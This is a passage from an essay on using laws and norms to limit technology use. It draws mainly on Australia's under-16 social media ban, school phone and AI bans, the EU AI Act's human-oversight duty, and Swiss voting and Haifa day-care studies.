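| Is there a clear line? | Yes | Yes | No, because it happens task by task |

The importance of a clear limit may be underrated. Thomas Schelling argued that "no nuclear weapons" is an easier limit to keep than "only small ones", because everyone can see where it lies. An office that automates a few more decisions each year never crosses a line that its staff or the public would recognise.

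States could still agree on narrow limits like the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only the few governments with nuclear weapons have to follow this norm, the line is fairly clear, and they would gain little by handing the decision to AI. However, outsiders cannot easily check whether they comply. The norm also does not stop a government from automating its tax office, welfare agency or police, which is where, according to Kulveit and colleagues, a state depends on its people.

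## Bans and mandates, and how they depend on norms

A law can bind every firm in a market at once, which a norm rarely does, but it may still fail to change what people do. The clearest recent test is Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube.

In *There Is a Better Way*, Bursztyn and Sunstein describe the basic argument for such a ban. Few teenagers want to leave social media by themselves, but a law could get them all to leave together, which many students in the TikTok experiment would have paid for.

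The Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. Teenagers and their parents face no penalty. The original maximum fine was A$49.5 million, but by October 2026 the regulator's guidance listed A$109.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

### How many teenagers left

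*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a statement from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the first official figure. The total is large, especially since it covers only the first half of December, but it doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms, because one child can have several accounts and can replace a lost one by giving a false birthdate.

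In *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed teenagers instead. They estimated that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban after four months, and only about 5% two months later.

Some teenagers would have stayed off social media without a ban, so the researchers could not count every non-user as adhering. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), adjusts for this by comparing 14- and 15-year-olds with Australians aged 16 to 18, who are free to use the platforms. In the spring, 64% of the younger group had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87% of the older group. If 87 in every 100 of the younger group would have used the platforms without a ban and 64 still did, then 23 of the 87 had stopped, or about 27%. A larger sample lowered the estimate to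 25%.

Other surveys found more use in the spring. The June figures come from the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, an article about the follow-up survey. The other two sources are eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) and a medical journal study, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | Ages | Measure | Before the ban | After three or four months | June 2026 |
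|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 10–15 | Has an account | 52% | 42% | – |
| eSafety | 10–15 | Used in past four weeks | 86% | 82% | – |
| Barnes and colleagues | 12–15 | Uses a restricted platform | – | Over 85% | – |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14–15 | Used in past week | – | 64% | 92% |

The fall from 25% to 5% may therefore overstate the real change. If the researchers calculated the June figure as they did in the spring, about 98% of older teenagers must have been using the platforms by then, up from 87%. The ban doesn't cover older teenagers, so it can't explain that rise, and the two samples probably differed in some other way. But adherence also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers who answered both surveys, so some of the fall is probably real.

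The law forbids only accounts, so a 14-year-old who watches YouTube without logging in complies with it but still counts as a user in these surveys. According to eSafety, the share of children with an account fell by a fifth, while the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth.

Barnes and colleagues also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over. If the ban worked, use should jump at 16, but they found no clear sign of this. They had designed the study to detect a jump of 45 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which may reflect a modest effect. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, notes that the sample was small and concentrated in one state.

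### What the thresholds predict

In the spring, Bursztyn and colleagues also asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to stop using social media before they would. Those under the ban said 68% on average. They guessed that about 30% of people their age had stopped, which was close to the researchers' own estimate, so correcting false beliefs, the remedy for pluralistic ignorance, would not have helped.

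Whether the ban would sustain itself depends on how teenagers' thresholds are distributed, not just on their average of two thirds. For abstention to hold at 70%, at least 70% of teenagers would need thresholds of 70% or lower. Bursztyn and colleagues plotted the answers and found that the share willing to abstain was below the share already abstaining at almost every level. The two shares were equal only at about 15%. If platforms closed enough accounts to get 70% of teenagers off social media and then relaxed enforcement, adherence would start falling again.

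A policy brief with a larger sample, also called *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), puts the stable level of adherence in the low single digits. Both versions correctly predicted that adherence would fall, and the brief's estimate was close to the level the June survey found. This is fairly good evidence for threshold models, although people can't know exactly what they would do in a situation they have never experienced.

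What friends do seems to matter more than what teenagers in general do. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who thought that none of their five closest friends used a banned platform, 15% used one themselves, compared with 86% of those who thought all five did. Teenagers choose friends like themselves, so this doesn't prove that friends caused the difference. But half of the teenagers in the June survey had left at least one platform and then come back, and 63% said that more of their friends were using social media than a month before.

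Leaving the platforms also didn't improve a teenager's reputation. According to the Max Planck Society, 45% of respondents thought that people who left were less popular, and 4% thought they were more popular. Those who stayed had about 1.8 times as many Instagram followers, but this is weak evidence of popularity, because someone who has stopped using Instagram has little reason to collect followers.

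The official survey offers some hope that norms are changing. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, a much larger drop than in actual use. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed also fell, from 23% to 17%. News coverage of the ban may have changed these beliefs before behaviour changed. That could help a norm start, but only if children don't soon discover that their classmates are still using social media.

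### A weakly enforced ban

Australia's experience does not yet show what a well-enforced ban would do. eSafety found that the most common reason children still had accounts, given by half of them, was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said a platform had wrongly estimated their age. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in October.

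Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, says the law's impact will take "generations" to measure (Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also thinks it is too early to call the policy a failure, and would judge it by sleep and mental health as well as by social media use. Waiting is reasonable because children who never open an account may miss it less than teenagers who had to give one up. But these children will also have friends and siblings over 16 who use the platforms openly.

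School classes make this harder because they mix ages. Among ten classmates, a 15-year-old typically has about four who are 16 or older, while a 14-year-old has only one. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest applying the ban by school grade rather than age, and combining it with campaigns, rewards for staying off, and other ways for teenagers to meet. They also favour time limits, which 72% of the under-16s they surveyed preferred to a ban. Bursztyn runs a company that makes tools for limiting screen time, and Duckworth advises it and owns shares, so both have a stake in the proposal for time limits.

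### School phone bans

Schools can enforce a ban on phones much more easily than platforms can enforce a ban from a distance. A teacher can see a phone and take it away, and everyone in the room has to go without their phone at the same time. If such a ban improves learning, that suggests enforcement on the spot could succeed where enforcement by platforms has failed.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students in Indian higher education. Alp Sungu, Pradeep Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen reported in 2025 that collecting phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked student in a group of 100 past about three others. Weaker students gained more. Students who experienced the ban also became more supportive of restricting phones. A rule can therefore win approval after it starts, provided people follow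 it and notice a benefit.

Results from schools are less encouraging. David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that test scores in a large Florida district rose by about one percentile in the second year of a phone ban, but suspensions increased in the first year, especially among Black students. Hunt Allcott, Thomas Dee and colleagues (2026) found that phone use dropped substantially in American schools that adopted lockable phone pouches, while average test scores hardly changed.

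A ban that works at school may not change behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared pupils at 30 English secondary schools, some with strict phone policies and others with permissive ones. Pupils at the strict schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but showed no clear difference in total phone use or well-being. The study did not assign the policies at random, so the strict schools may have differed in other ways.

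### Bans on AI

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City's restrictions cover elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). No study has yet measured how either policy affects learning.

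New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, then dropped the policy four months later. That block did not cover students' own phones or home computers. The new restrictions may have more support from parents, since about half of the American parents in the willingness-to-pay experiments would have preferred that no student use AI.

A school can stop pupils from using chatbots in class almost as easily as it can stop them from using phones, but homework is harder to control. Suppose a pupil writes one essay a week in class and three at home, and always uses AI when she can. A perfectly enforced school ban would affect only a quarter of her essays. If the school moved two of the homework essays into lesson time, she would write three quarters of her essays herself without anybody inspecting her laptop. But this would take lesson time from other work,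 and a total ban would also exclude tools like the GPT Tutor in Turkey, which largely avoided harming learning.

Italy provides the best evidence of what happens when a government suddenly cuts off public access to a chatbot. At the end of March 2023, its privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks increased. The programmers may also have found other ways to work, but the study gives little reason to think that blocking one chatbot would reduce people's reliance on AI for long.

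A narrower ban can work better if all the main suppliers take part. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several large AI companies switched off their chatbots' ability to answer questions from photographs. Students could not easily turn to another popular chatbot, and the restriction applied only during the hours when cheating mattered most. Exam halls also have invigilators, so we can't tell how much cheating the companies prevented.

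### A duty to keep people in charge

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" uses of AI rather than banning them. These uses include hiring, school admissions and decisions about welfare. Developers must design the systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. This addresses gradual disempowerment more directly than school bans do, because it applies to employers and governments.

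The duty was supposed to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to delay it until 2 December 2027 for these uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Its effects are therefore still unknown.

Earlier research gives reasons to doubt that people can oversee AI effectively. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies rely on, and that requiring it can make a flawed system seem acceptable. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Even very experienced radiologists were right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

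The Act requires organisations to warn overseers about this tendency to defer to AI, but a workplace can discourage disagreement without breaking any rule. Suppose a welfare officer has to process 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. Approving one takes two minutes and overturning one takes 20, because she has to write a justification. Approving all 200 would take 400 minutes, leaving her 80. Each reversal adds 18 minutes, so she has time for only four, or 2% of her cases, however many mistakes the AI makes.

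The law can require an officer to take part in each decision and give her the power to overrule the AI. Whether she uses that power depends largely on what her manager and colleagues expect. If they treat reversals as a normal part of the job and give her time for them, she can have real influence. If they see reversals as a nuisance, the AI may in effect make nearly all the decisions, even though an officer takes part in each one.

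### How a law can strengthen a norm

Laws can change behaviour by marking what is acceptable, even when the penalty is trivial. Legal scholars call this the expressive effect of law. The economist Patricia Funk studied it in Switzerland, where some cantons legally required people to vote but imposed only a token fine on those who didn't. In 2007, she found that turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished the requirement. The fine is unlikely to have forced many people to vote, which suggests that the law had sustained a belief that good citizens do so.

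Cantons may have abolished the duty because people already cared less about voting, so some of the fall could have happened anyway. A law also doesn't always create a lasting norm. Michael Bechtel, Dominik Hangartner and Lukas Schmid found that compulsory voting in the canton of Vaud from 1925 to 1948 raised turnout in national referendums by about 30 percentage points, but the effect disappeared soon after the law ended.

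Another Swiss reform shows why it matters whether people can see one another comply. Cantons gradually introduced postal voting, which saved people a trip but made it harder for neighbours to notice who hadn't voted. Funk (2010) found that turnout barely rose overall, and that it did worse in small communities than in large ones. Some people had apparently been voting partly to be seen by their neighbours.

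Laws about private AI use are therefore likely to have a weaker expressive effect, because other people can't see whether someone complies, just as they can't see whether someone votes by post. Bursztyn and colleagues make a similar point about Australia, where teenagers aren't legally supposed to have social media accounts but see their classmates openly using them. A school rule that has pupils write together in class would be more likely to have an expressive effect, because they could see one another following it.

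### How a penalty can weaken a norm

A penalty can also crowd out a norm instead of strengthening it. The standard example is an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, published in 2000, at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, which meant a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centres began fining parents who were more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, or less than $3, and the monthly fee was 1,400 shekels.

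Late arrivals rose over the following weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level, with no similar rise at the four centres that had no fine. Parents seem to have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teacher and started treating the fine as a price for extra care. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but parents continued to arrive late just as often, so removing the fine did not restore the norm, at least during the four weeks that remained in the study.

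Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest another explanation, that parents had feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their child's place, until the fine showed them how mild the consequences were. Under either explanation, a larger penalty might have worked. A school that takes five marks off an essay for using AI could have the same problem, because a student might decide that a free evening is worth losing five marks.

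Small charges can sometimes work as intended. In 2002, Ireland introduced a charge of 15 cents for plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by more than 90%. Shoppers had probably felt little guilt about taking free bags, so there was little guilt for the charge to replace, whereas the Haifa parents already had a relationship with the teacher that discouraged them from being late. The Irish government had also explained that the charge was meant to reduce litter, and shoppers had to ask for a bag in front of other people.

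### When each needs the other

Both effects fit into one calculation. A student will avoid using a chatbot for her essay if the expected penalty, disapproval and her own guilt together outweigh what she gains by using it. Suppose the gain is 10 in invented units. The school catches one use in 50 and imposes a penalty of 150, so the expected penalty is 3.

| Situation | Disapproval and guilt | Expected penalty | Total cost | Does she use AI? |
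|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm alone | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| Rule alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Rule and norm | 8 | 3 | 11 | No |
| Rule that crowds out part of the norm | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

To stop her, the school would need a penalty of more than 500 without the norm, but only more than 100 with it. The larger penalty might mean expelling students over a single essay. A rule therefore depends most on a norm when violations are hard to detect, as with homework. When detection is nearly certain, as with a phone on a desk, a mild penalty can work even if students resent it.

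A norm also affects how many violations the authorities hear about. In a 2017 model, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson assume that people who break a law won't report others for breaking it. If a law is so strict that most people break it, hardly anyone is left to report violations, and enforcement collapses. A milder law that most people obey can work better, and the government can tighten it as behaviour changes. A school might start by banning AI only for first drafts, which many students already write themselves, and later extend the ban to other work.

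A norm, in turn, most needs a rule to get started when each person would abstain if enough others did, but nobody wants to go first. In the earlier example of 100 students with a tipping point of 40, a teacher could enforce a ban until 45 were abstaining, which would happen within a term. If she then stopped enforcing it, the number abstaining would still rise to 70.

Many situations have no such tipping point. Australian teenagers' thresholds imply that adherence would fall from almost any level once enforcement stopped, so the government would have to keep enforcing the ban until those thresholds changed. The same is true where abstaining always puts people at a disadvantage. If a firm loses customers by keeping its human staff while rivals use AI, a temporary law wouldn't help it for long. Even after every firm had followed the law for a year, it would lose customers again if one rival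 went back to AI.

Lasting enforcement can still change people's preferences. The Indian students came to like restrictions they had experienced, and smoking bans helped make smoking less acceptable. But both rules changed what people saw every day, which a ban that most people secretly ignore cannot do.

### Evasion, enforcement and liberty

Evasion can do harm beyond making a rule less effective. Among parents whose children used social media, the share who didn't know about that use rose from 23% at the start of the Australian ban to 33% three months later. One parent told eSafety that their child had deleted the apps at first and then gone back to them "sneakily". A child who hides her use is less likely to ask for help if something goes wrong. Children also moved some of their time to other services. The share using messaging services daily rose from 41% to 52%, though children did not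 use AI chatbots more often.

Earlier laws limiting screen time in China and South Korea also failed, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, whose writers hope the Australian law succeeds. David Zendle and colleagues studied more than seven billion hours of video game play in China, where a 2019 law limited how long minors could play. They found no evidence that heavy play had decreased, although their data covered players of all ages.

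Enforcing a ban on AI can also hurt people who obey it. If 1,000 honest students at a school each handed in 20 essays a year, and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the essays, there would be 200 false accusations a year. Some students may also be wrongly flagged more often than others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven early detectors on essays by non-native English speakers, and on average the detectors classified 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors are better, but a student whose essay is wrongly flagged still has difficulty proving that she wrote it.

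The ban's effect on liberty is now before Australia's highest court, which heard two challenges in November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)). Reddit makes the same argument and also objects on privacy grounds. Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026)). The communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that the law protects a child's right to be free from harm.

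A total ban also takes the product away from people who were using it sensibly. AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* describes an Adelaide University study of more than 100,000 Australian children, in which moderate users of social media had better well-being than heavy users or non-users. Happier children may have more friends to talk to online, so the study doesn't prove that moderate use is good for them. Australia's Human Rights Commission warns that the ban may isolate young people and cut them off from information and support.

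How much a rule about AI restricts liberty depends heavily on whom it binds. To keep minors away from chatbots, companies would have to check the ages of adults too. To stop people from using AI for their own letters and essays, somebody would have to monitor what they write at home, which few people would accept to protect their writing skills. A rule for a welfare agency is much less intrusive because auditors can check compliance without searching anyone's laptop. They can compare the AI's recommendations with the final decisions, see how long officers spent on each case, and, if no officer ever disagreed with the AI, ask why.
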